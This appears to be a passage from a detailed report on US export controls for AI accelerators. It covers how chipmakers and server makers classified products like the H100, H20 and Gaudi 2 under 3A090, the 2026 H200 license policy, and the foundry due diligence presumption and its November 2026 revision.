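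Exporters don't add the chips' TPPs together to classify a server, but they need the total for other purposes. The regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 require a license application to state the total TPP of each item, which is 126,656 for the server with H100s. The data center rule of November 2026 also uses a total, with a limit of 12 million TPP. An operator renting these servers to a company headquartered in China would be just below that limit with 94 servers and above it with 95. By contrast, the license policy for China and Macau that BIS introduced in January 2026 offers case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A single H100 is within both limits.

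Shipping the server and the accelerators separately does not avoid the controls. The empty server keeps its less restrictive classification, but the accelerator modules are still in 4A090.a or a .z paragraph. Installation instructions may also need checking, because BIS considers inserting a card into a slot to be "development" or "production" if the computer then reaches the 3A090 limits, and technology "required" for that step can fall under 4E001, the entry for computer technology. A card that simply plugs in may involve little such technology, but an engineer who sends a foreign customer unpublished design data for integrating eight accelerators should classify the data first.

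## How chipmakers and server makers classified their products

Chipmakers rarely publish the reasoning behind an ECCN, but companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors when an export restriction threatens their sales. Nvidia's securities filings are therefore the fullest public record of how a company applied the advanced computing entries. They also show that many of the limits on its chips came from government notices rather than the Commerce Control List (CCL). Nvidia faced six main restrictions between 2022 and 2025, four of them imposed by notice, not counting the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

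| Date | Source of the limit | Nvidia products affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letter | A100, H100 and future chips that match the A100 |
| October 2022 | CCL, first version of 3A090 | A100 and H100 |
| July 2023 | Notice to Nvidia | Some A100 and H100 products for certain customers and regions outside China, including parts of the Middle East |
| October 17, 2023 | CCL, revised 3A090, effective November 17 | The same chips, the A800, the H800 and several others |
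| October 23, 2023 | Notice to Nvidia | Data center chips already covered by the revised entry, with immediate effect |
| April 2025 | Notice to Nvidia | H20 and chips that match its memory or link speeds |

### Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. According to the filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022), the requirement also covered future Nvidia chips roughly equal to the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips. It extended to systems containing any of these chips and to technology for supporting or developing them.

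The government said it wanted to keep the chips from military users. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) connected the requirement to an "is informed" letter under section 744.21 of the EAR, the section on military end uses. Since 3A090 did not exist yet, Nvidia could not have found this requirement by reading the CCL.

Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales to China that quarter might be affected if customers did not want its "alternative product offerings" or could not get licenses in time. So the company was already considering substitutes six weeks before BIS published 3A090.

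The October 2022 entry used the same two measures as the letter. Nvidia designed the H800 the same way as the A800, keeping the original chip's computing speed but slowing its links. The H800's links reportedly ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

In November 2022 Nvidia told The Verge that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (statement reproduced in technology24foryou, 2023). The first version of 3A090 also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so the A800 would still have been covered if a customer could have restored the faster links with new software.

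That statement is Nvidia's own reading of the rule. The public record does not show whether the company asked BIS to classify the A800 or the H800.

### The revised entry of October 2023

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), filed the day BIS announced the revised 3A090, gave a partial list of products that the new thresholds covered: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Systems containing any of these chips, such as Nvidia's DGX and HGX machines, also needed a license for the affected destinations. This time the limit came from the CCL, and the same-day filing suggests that Nvidia compared its catalog with the thresholds itself.

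The rule gave companies 30 days before it took effect. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the deadline. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among these products.

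The RTX 4090 and the L40 are on the first list but not this one. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card. The L40 is a data center card, but its TPP is 2,896 by Nvidia's figures, less than half the L40S's 5,864. Both appear to have kept the November date. For the other chips, the CCL set the thresholds and the notice set the effective date.

### The RTX 4090 D and the H20

Nvidia then designed products for the new thresholds. In December 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China with 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090. If its performance falls in proportion to the number of cores, its TPP is about 4,707, which is 2 percent below the gaming card threshold of 4,800. Nvidia said it had "extensively engaged" with the government while developing the card, but the public record does not show whether that meant a classification request or a few meetings.

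The H20, a data center chip, had to meet a harder test. As the calculation in the previous section shows, its TPP was 32 points below the level that would have placed it in 3A090. The public record also does not show whether Nvidia requested a classification for it.

Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to about 15 percent of the H100's but gave it faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters when a language model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Computing speed matters more in training. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggests, and 3A090 has no threshold for a processor's memory speed.

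On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other countries in Country Group D:5, or to companies headquartered in those countries. Nvidia (2025) said in a filing that the requirement also covered any circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. Five days later it told Nvidia that the requirement would apply indefinitely.

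Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

The notice did not change the H20's classification, so the chip falls outside the data center rule of November 2026, which covers only 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z items, as Morrison Foerster explains. An exporter that knows a data center in Malaysia will rent thousands of H20s to a Chinese company does not need a license under that rule, but would need one for the same computing power in H100s.

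The government began licensing some H20 sales to China in August 2025. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, but they never put this in a regulation.

### AMD

AMD also received a notice in August 2022. The company said it could no longer export its MI250 accelerator to China without a license but that it believed the older MI100 was unaffected. A year later, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that AMD saw an opportunity to develop products for China that complied with the export controls.

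In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear an accelerator for China that was less powerful than those it sold elsewhere. Press reports called the chip the MI309. Officials reportedly answered that it was still too powerful and that AMD would need a license. The reports do not establish whether AMD filed a classification request, asked for an advisory opinion or raised the chip in a meeting, and they do not give an ECCN.

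The officials may have found that the chip met one of the thresholds in 3A090, or they may have imposed a requirement on a chip outside the entry, as they did with the H20 a year later. AMD's usual design makes it unusually complicated to determine whether a chip meets the thresholds. Its MI300 accelerators combine a dozen logic dies with a total area of roughly 2,400 square millimeters, according to outside estimates. If all of them count toward the applicable die area, a slower version of the package could have a TPP of up to about 3,840 and still fall outside 3A090, because its performance density would be below 1.6. A chip with one large die would need a TPP below 2,400 to stay outside the entry. An error in the area of the supporting dies could therefore change the classification, so AMD would have had good reason to ask before selling such a chip.

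The MI308, another of AMD's accelerators for China, came under a license requirement in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). AMD expected the requirement to cost it about $800 million, according to the newsletter article *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. As with the H20, the requirement was based on features that 3A090 does not measure.

### Intel

Intel's Gaudi 2 accelerator shows how precisely a company could design a product for the 2022 test. The ordinary version has 24 Ethernet ports for links to other chips, while the version Intel launched in China in July 2023 has 21.

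Each port carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction, or 25 gigabytes per second in both directions together. The chip's connection to its host computer adds 64 gigabytes per second. The totals are:

- 24 ports: 24 × 25 + 64 = 664 gigabytes per second
- 22 ports: 22 × 25 + 64 = 614 gigabytes per second
- 21 ports: 21 × 25 + 64 = 589 gigabytes per second

The threshold was 600, so Intel could offer at most 21 ports. This probably explains the number, though the public record does not show Intel's reasoning or whether it asked BIS for a classification.

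The design lasted only a few months. Gaudi 2 performs 865 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 6,920, so the revised 3A090 covered it regardless of how many ports it had.

An Intel white paper of April 2024 listed two versions of Gaudi 3 for China, the HL-328 and the HL-388, limited to 450 watts, compared with up to 900 for the ordinary module. TPP does not depend on electricity use, so a lower power limit helps with classification only if it also lowers the peak rate that Intel claims for the chip. The ordinary Gaudi 3 has a TPP of 14,680, so Intel would have had to cut the peak rate by about two-thirds to get below 4,800. Even then, the chip could fall under 3A090.b.

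In April 2025 Intel told its Chinese customers what the new license requirement meant for them. According to the Financial Times, Intel said a chip needed a license if it had any of these features:

- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's filing instead described the limit by comparison with the H20, which has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. A chip with 2,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would need a license by Intel's account but would not clearly meet the description in Nvidia's filing. Nvidia may have received the same figures and summarized them for investors, or the two companies may have received different letters. A smaller chipmaker reading these reports could not tell which limit, if any, applied to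 it.

### The January 2026 policy for H200-class chips

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its license policy for some restricted chips. It had previously reviewed license applications for China with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832 and it is in 3A090.a.

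These limits determine how BIS reviews an application. They do not change any ECCN, and the chips still need a license. The manufacturers' figures give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Case-by-case review possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names the H200 and MI325X in the rule as examples. The MI325X is only 81 points below the TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that limit with the chip in mind.

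The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or divert foundry capacity from them. Total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount US customers have received. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, for example, it can export at most 300,000. The chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

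The policy covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for reexports and for exports from abroad. The foundry TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia can't use the new policy to ship the chips directly from there to China. The chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

### What the outside test checks

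An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, but it can choose a sample instead of testing every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. The laboratory confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and built-in memory capacity do not exceed the values in the license application. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave.

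The laboratory test checks whether the goods are eligible for a license and match the application. The laboratory does not decide the ECCN, but it does confirm one important input, the TPP, which the rule defines the same way as 3A090. If an exporter declares a TPP of 15,832 and the laboratory measures more, the exporter has a problem with both the license and its technical file.

But the rule does not require the laboratory to measure die area, so the test does not establish performance density. The test also does not determine whether the chip is meant for data centers, or which encryption entry describes a finished server. A chip that is slower than stated in the application also passes, even if its true speed would put it under a less strict paragraph.

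The more serious gap is that the laboratory tests only products that a company has already decided need a license. If a company wrongly concludes that its chip is outside 3A090, it has no reason to apply, and no laboratory tests the chip. Testing for classification errors would require sampling products that companies ship without a license. BIS says in the rule that it will routinely check parts of the exporter's certification, but only for companies that apply.

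### What happened to the H200 licenses

In its press release on the rule, BIS (2026) quoted its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". BIS began granting licenses for small quantities in February. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China.

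By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which approved the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its US license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume. A US license and a clean laboratory report had met the US requirements for the sale, but about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval.

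### How server makers get from the chip's code to their own

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro all sell servers built around Nvidia's HGX boards, which carry eight accelerators, as well as servers that take ordinary plug-in cards. Customers can look up an ECCN by model or part number, or ask the company for it. Listings usually give the code without the TPP or die area used to determine it, so customers who rely on the code cannot check it.

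Server makers also depend on chipmakers for the peak rate and the exact die area. A company that offers the same chassis with different brands of accelerator needs these figures from each supplier. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680 can hold eight accelerators from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. The TPP of each accelerator is 15,832 for Nvidia's H100, 20,919 for AMD's MI300X and 14,680 for Intel's Gaudi 3. All three are well above the 4,800 threshold, so a small error by the supplier would not change the classification.

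Nvidia said in its October 2023 filing that any system with one of its covered chips needed a license, but the filing could not give server makers an ECCN for their own machines. A server's ECCN also depends on its 64-bit performance and encryption, as the worked example of the H100 server showed. Two companies can therefore use the same HGX board and correctly list one machine under 4A003.z and the other under 5A992.z. A customer comparing the codes might wrongly think that the companies disagree.

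The cards installed in a server affect its classification more than its model name does. The results below come from applying the CCL to Nvidia's figures for plug-in cards in a server that, without them, belongs in 5A992.c because of its mass-market encryption. Nvidia designed one of the cards, the L20, for China.

| Cards installed | TPP of each chip | Performance density | Limits met | ECCN of the server |
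|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 5A992.c |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | None | 5A992.c |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.59 | 3A090.a | 5A992.z |
| L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | 3A090.b | 5A992.z |
| L40S | 5,864 | 9.64 | 3A090.a | 5A992.z |

The L20 and the L4 have almost the same TPP, but the L4 has a much smaller die and therefore a higher density. The L20 stays outside 3A090 because its density is 0.06 below the limit of 3.2.

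The rows for the L4 and the L40 are odder still. The L40 is about 50 percent faster than the L4, yet it meets only the limits of 3A090.b, so an exporter may be able to send a server with L40s to China under License Exception NAC. The exporter can't use that exception for a server with the slower L4s. Both servers have the code 5A992.z, so to know which treatment applies, a customer also has to ask which limits the chips meet.

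A company can therefore safely use a single ECCN for a model only if every configuration has the same code. Otherwise, it needs a separate entry for each set of accelerators, or a rule in its ordering system that changes the code when a customer adds a card. The service department needs the same rule for cards it installs later.

Lenovo's product guides mark certain accelerator cards as "controlled", meaning that Lenovo does not offer them in some markets. This label is easier for a salesperson to use than an ECCN, but it doesn't replace one on an export document. Unlike its American competitors, Lenovo has a parent company in Hong Kong, and since 2023 exporters have needed a license to send 3A090 and 4A090 products to companies headquartered in China. The supplier's classification therefore matters to Lenovo even before it builds a server.

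Published classification tables are least useful for the H20. A server with eight H20s has the same ECCN as an empty one, but the April 2025 notice required Nvidia to get a license for the chip. A customer who relied on the ECCN alone would not have learned of this restriction. The public record does not show whether Dell, HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro received a similar notice, or whether any of them asked BIS to classify an H20 server.

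### Evasion or compliance?

Critics of the A800, the H20 and the China version of Gaudi 2 say that designing a chip to fall just below a threshold evades the controls, because the buyer still gets much of what the government wanted to withhold. The chipmakers say they followed a published rule.

At a defense conference in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still let China do advanced AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia said it was following the government's clear guidelines and working on products that complied. About a week after the speech, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia should sell AI chips to China for commercial use, as long as they were not the most powerful ones.

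On the law as it stood, the companies have the better argument. An ECCN covers the items its parameters describe, so it does not cover a chip below the threshold. BIS chose and published the numbers, and chip designers need to know such limits well before production starts. The government's response supports this view. It rewrote the entry instead of treating the A800 as already covered by 3A090, and it gave companies 30 days' notice, though it later withdrew most of that notice for Nvidia. By then Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 for almost a year.

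The critics have a stronger case on policy. A threshold is a rough substitute for what the government cares about, and a company that designs for it will look for useful features the threshold doesn't measure. Nvidia improved its chips for customers in China through raw computing speed in the A800, since slower links were enough to take that chip out of the entry, and through memory speed in the H20.

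Some critics argued that customers were using these chips illegally. The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, wrote in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the rule on supercomputers. It made a similar claim about the machine that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

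The supercomputer rule applies to how buyers use chips, and it can cover chips outside 3A090. Its definition of a supercomputer includes a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 reportedly performs 44 trillion, so reaching that threshold would take about 4,550 chips. A buyer could therefore need a license for a large cluster even if Nvidia had classified every chip in it correctly. The quoted think tank passage does not establish whether Tencent or DeepSeek had enough chips, packed closely enough, to meet the definition.

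That month, Congress began investigating whether Nvidia had broken earlier export rules. Nvidia replied that "we follow the government's directions to the letter". The reply addresses the charge that Nvidia ignored a restriction, but not the objection that the restriction was based on the wrong measure.

Designing products to stay within US export thresholds has also become a legal risk in China. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. They said this violated the conditions under which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking equipment maker Mellanox. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US law.

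BIS could respond to each new design by adding a parameter to 3A090. This would keep the limits public but give companies a new limit to design around. A notice like the one on the H20 is harder to design around, but it can stop the sales of a company that followed the CCL. Nvidia had committed billions of dollars to the H20, which 3A090 did not cover, and lost most of the market for it in one day.

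The January 2026 policy also removes much of the incentive to make chips only for China. It limits exports of a chip to China to half of what US customers have received, so a chip made only for China has a limit of zero. A company that wants case-by-case review has to offer China a product that US customers also buy. It can still design a chip for China that stays outside 3A090, but it has to allow for another notice like the one in April 2025.

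## Presumed classification for chips made by foundries

Nvidia and AMD can calculate their chips' TPP because they designed them. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, knows much less about the chips it makes. It is often the first to export a chip, so it needs an ECCN, but it has traditionally relied on its customers to tell it how fast their chips are.

In its January 2025 rule on foundries, BIS explained why a foundry can't easily check what a customer says about a chip. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design files, and even an engineer who has the files may struggle to work out the finished chip's performance. The foundry prints many copies of a die on a silicon wafer, but another company may cut the wafer and package the dies. If that company combines several dies in one package, the finished chip can exceed thresholds that none of the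 dies exceeds alone.

In October 2023, before it adopted the presumption, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the chip had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. BIS later found that smaller chips can meet the limits of 3A090 too. Nvidia's L4, for example, falls under 3A090.a but has about 36 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. A bare die also leaves the foundry without memory, so the foundry may not know what memory the packager will add.

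### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

The Chinese company Huawei sells AI processors called Ascend. US export restrictions have largely cut the company off from foreign foundries since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, found that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, had made a key computing die inside Huawei's processors.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS in August 2026 that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if the dies were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. The specifications that Sophgo gave TSMC are not public.

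The TechInsights finding is strong evidence of who made the dies but does not show who passed them on. Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had never had a business relationship with Huawei. BIS nevertheless added Sophgo and 15 other entities to the Entity List in January 2025, around the time of the foundry rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, about twice the value of the wafers. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in his letter sixteen months after the Reuters report, and no settlement appears to have become public since.

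### What BIS presumes

The January 2025 rule, often called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect on January 16, and companies had to comply from January 31. It added Note 1 to 3A090.a, which covers front-end fabricators and outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a "front-end fabricator" as the company that creates the circuits on the wafer, through steps such as photolithography and etching. An OSAT company packages and tests chips for others.

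When either of them exports an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", the note creates "a presumption that the item is 3A090.a and designed or marketed for datacenters". A company that cannot overcome the presumption must meet all license requirements for 3A090.a, regardless of the chip's performance.

The presumption covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. This definition does not depend on speed, so it includes nearly every recent smartphone processor and many chips for cars and network equipment. BIS chose the node as a criterion because a foundry always knows which of its processes it used. The rule applies to foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because the EAR cover certain foreign-made chips produced with US technology, software or tools.

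The presumption about data centers stops a customer from keeping an accelerator with a TPP below 4,800 out of 3A090 just by calling it a chip for cars. The presumption also prevents the foundry from using License Exception NAC.

### How a foundry overcomes the presumption

A foundry can rely on a chip's designer if BIS has approved that designer. According to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, the designer attests that the chip falls below the relevant performance threshold. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Infineon, Sony, Boeing and Tesla. Other companies can apply by sending BIS an advisory opinion request detailing their ownership and record-keeping. An interagency committee considers their compliance history, their relationships with other companies and their ability to prevent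 diversion. A refusal creates no new license requirement. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, cannot get approval.

A designer that is not on the list can still be "authorized" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which cover most US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, and the foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter. The report includes a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether a party seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any "yes" answer before it ships the chips. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while many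 companies design them.

BIS meant authorization to be temporary for most designers. Under the January 2025 text, until April 13, 2026, a designer needed only to meet these conditions. After that date, it must also have applied for approved status, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applies. A designer that applied on April 13 would lose its authorization on October 10 unless BIS approved it by then. BIS changed a date in the foundry note in April 2026, probably this one, so these dates may be outdated and are worth checking against the current text.

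If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry can still overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This figure is the rule's "aggregated approximated transistor count". The foundry adds up the transistors on all the dies in the package, and can estimate them by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of its process, without examining the design. At 150 million transistors per square millimeter, for example, a chip reaches 30 billion at 200 square millimeters. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 text raises the limit to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

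An approved OSAT company can package the chip and confirm the count instead. BIS's initial list has 24 such companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

### A phone chip and an accelerator

Two example chips are both outside 3A090 on their true performance. One is a phone processor with a single die of 20 billion transistors and a TPP of 300. The other is a slow data center accelerator with a TPP of 1,500, but its package holds high-bandwidth memory and two dies of 25 billion transistors each. The table gives the result for each chip under the January 2025 rule.

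| Designer and packager | Phone chip | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer, any packager | Overcome by the designer's attestation | Overcome by the designer's attestation |
| Authorized designer, any packager | Overcome, with quarterly reports | Overcome, with quarterly reports |
| Other designer; the foundry packages in Taiwan | Overcome at 20 billion transistors | Stands at 50 billion |
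| Other designer; an approved OSAT company packages | Overcome at 20 billion transistors | Stands at 50 billion |
| Other designer; another company packages | Stands | Stands |

Each accelerator die is below the limit, so the accelerator would have passed a test that counted each die separately. Counting the whole package prevents a customer from avoiding the limit by splitting a chip into two dies. But it also means that if a start-up outside the authorized countries designed this accelerator, the foundry has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip even though its TPP is below every threshold.

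The phone chip can also fail if the customer sends the wafers to a packager that BIS has not approved. Sophgo's orders would have failed both because a Chinese company could be neither approved nor authorized and because, according to Moolenaar's letter, the dies left TSMC unpackaged. TSMC would have needed a license regardless of what Sophgo said about the dies' speed.

When the presumption stands, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing is also unavailable. The exception lets companies send advanced chips to many private firms abroad for development or production, including packaging. Since January 2025, it has covered 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized designer designed them. A foundry can therefore find it easier to ship a powerful Nvidia die to a foreign packager than to ship the start-up's slow die.

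### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, commented to BIS in March 2025 that it accepted the aim of preventing diversion but objected to how much the presumption covers. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since these are far below the limit and unlikely to train AI models. It suggested limiting the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as die-to-die connections, if BIS was worried that somebody would join many small dies together. This seems reasonable because the foundry would no longer have to collect evidence about simple chips, though it would still need evidence for the phone chip with 20 billion transistors.

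The association also wanted an exemption for "multi-project wafers", on which several designers share the cost of making prototypes, typically a few hundred dies of each design. It argued that cutting the wafer fixes each die's transistor count, but this does not address BIS's point that dies can be combined later. The small quantities are a better argument, because a few hundred weak prototypes cannot equip a large data center. As a fallback, the association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shared run for each end user. It asked for similar relief for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes and gets back after packaging.

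A foundry working for a designer without BIS status needs the OSAT company's attestation before shipping the wafer. At that point the OSAT company has no finished chip to examine, so it can only attest to the package it plans to build. That may be enough when the parties are honest, but it gives BIS weaker evidence than the term "final packaged" implies.

Another request concerns whether "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing, count toward the transistor limit. If the foundry has to count them, a chip with 29 billion working transistors and 2 billion dummies would exceed the limit. An estimate from the die area would include the dummies automatically. The association also asked BIS to confirm that subsidiaries share their parent's approved status, and warned that foreign packagers would otherwise take business from US-owned ones.

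The association also argued that only the company that packages a chip can verify the transistor count, so BIS should not approve companies that merely test chips. BIS announced none of these changes in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

### A classification without a license requirement

For more than a year, it was unclear how much the presumption still mattered. Note 1 assigns a classification, but the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. After BIS set that rule aside in May 2025, foundries could not be sure whether a chip in 3A090.a still needed a license for a destination such as Singapore.

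Members of both parties pressed BIS to settle this. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked it to deal with custom chips ordered by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Warren argued in her letter that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the license requirement that made it work. She also pointed out that BIS had uploaded a set of FAQs that month under a file name containing "fdd", short for Foundry Due Diligence, and later renamed the file. The published FAQs did not address the foundry rule.

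Warren's claim that BIS's actions had brought back the circumstances that let Huawei obtain its chips is too strong for the Sophgo case. Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, and in BIS's view exporters needed a license throughout this period to send 3A090.a chips to companies headquartered in China. The gap concerned customers in third countries whose Chinese owners the foundry did not know about. TSMC would have had to discover the owner to know that it needed a license for such a customer's chip, whereas a worldwide requirement would have made a license necessary unless TSMC could overcome the presumption.

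The uncertainty may have had little effect on what the large foundries did. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and others had kept following the rule. He asked BIS either to issue guidance confirming the worldwide requirement for foundries or to write a separate requirement into the regulations.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, ended the worldwide requirement, added five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to the destinations that need a license, and made the presumption harder to overcome. According to BIS's summary, the change affects designers in "destinations which face a license requirement for SI chips". Morrison Foerster adds that the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters can matter as well as the designer's own location.

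이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries and OSAT companies can no longer use the transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five added countries or in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. These groups include China, Russia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The only remaining option is for the designer to be approved or authorized. According to the article, this is likely to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, because small designers without BIS status were the main users of the transistor count.

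| Designer | BIS status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Headquartered in Germany, no foreign parent | Approved, or authorized for a limited time | Usable |
| Headquartered in Chile, no foreign parent | Approved only | Usable |
| Headquartered in Singapore, no foreign parent | Approved only | No longer usable |
| Headquartered in China | Not available | No longer usable |

The last row may be the most important commercially. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes for the Chinese company, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, such a chip could overcome the presumption if TSMC or an approved OSAT company packaged it. Under the November rule, as the Korean article describes it, a Chinese designer cannot overcome the presumption, so the foundry would need a license to send it even a phone chip. A Chinese company would also gain nothing by dividing an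 accelerator into dies below 30 billion transistors, a method that BIS had described in 2025.

A Singapore start-up's 20-billion-transistor phone chip now falls under the presumption, so the foundry needs a license to ship it to Singapore until BIS approves the designer. If the start-up belongs to an American company, the exemption for US-headquartered buyers may remove the license requirement. If a German company designs the chip at an office in Singapore, the result depends on who counts as the designer. The German parent may qualify for authorization, but a separate Singaporean subsidiary probably does not, which makes the association's question about subsidiaries more pressing.

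The presumption has less effect in other countries than it did in January 2025. If the start-up is in Chile and its accelerator has 50 billion transistors, the foundry must still treat the chip as 3A090.a, but 3A090.a chips no longer need a license just because they are going to Chile. If the start-up were a front for a Chinese company, the foundry would need a license because of the Chinese parent, but only the foundry's own checks would reveal that parent. BIS says foundries must look for direct and indirect ownership by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but both measures depend on someone noticing the front company first.

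### What the designer's own classification is still worth

Unlike an ordinary exporter, a foundry has to classify a chip as 3A090.a until it has collected one of the kinds of evidence that BIS accepts for using another code. If it ships the chip without that evidence to a place where 3A090.a requires a license, showing that the chip was slow is not a sufficient defense.

Whether a foundry can use a designer's classification to overcome the presumption depends on who the designer is. The foundry can use Apple's attestation about its phone chip because Apple is on the approved list. If an unlisted designer in Chile makes the same calculation just as carefully, the foundry can't use it and has to rely on the transistor count. Foundries therefore still depend on their customers' word, but BIS has limited this mainly to companies that government agencies have vetted and that would have much to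 lose if they lied.

A BIS classification determination may not help the unlisted designer either, because it is not among the ways Note 1 lists to overcome the presumption. A foundry with a determination would have a good argument that BIS had already examined the chip, but asking for an advisory opinion on whether the presumption still applies would be safer.

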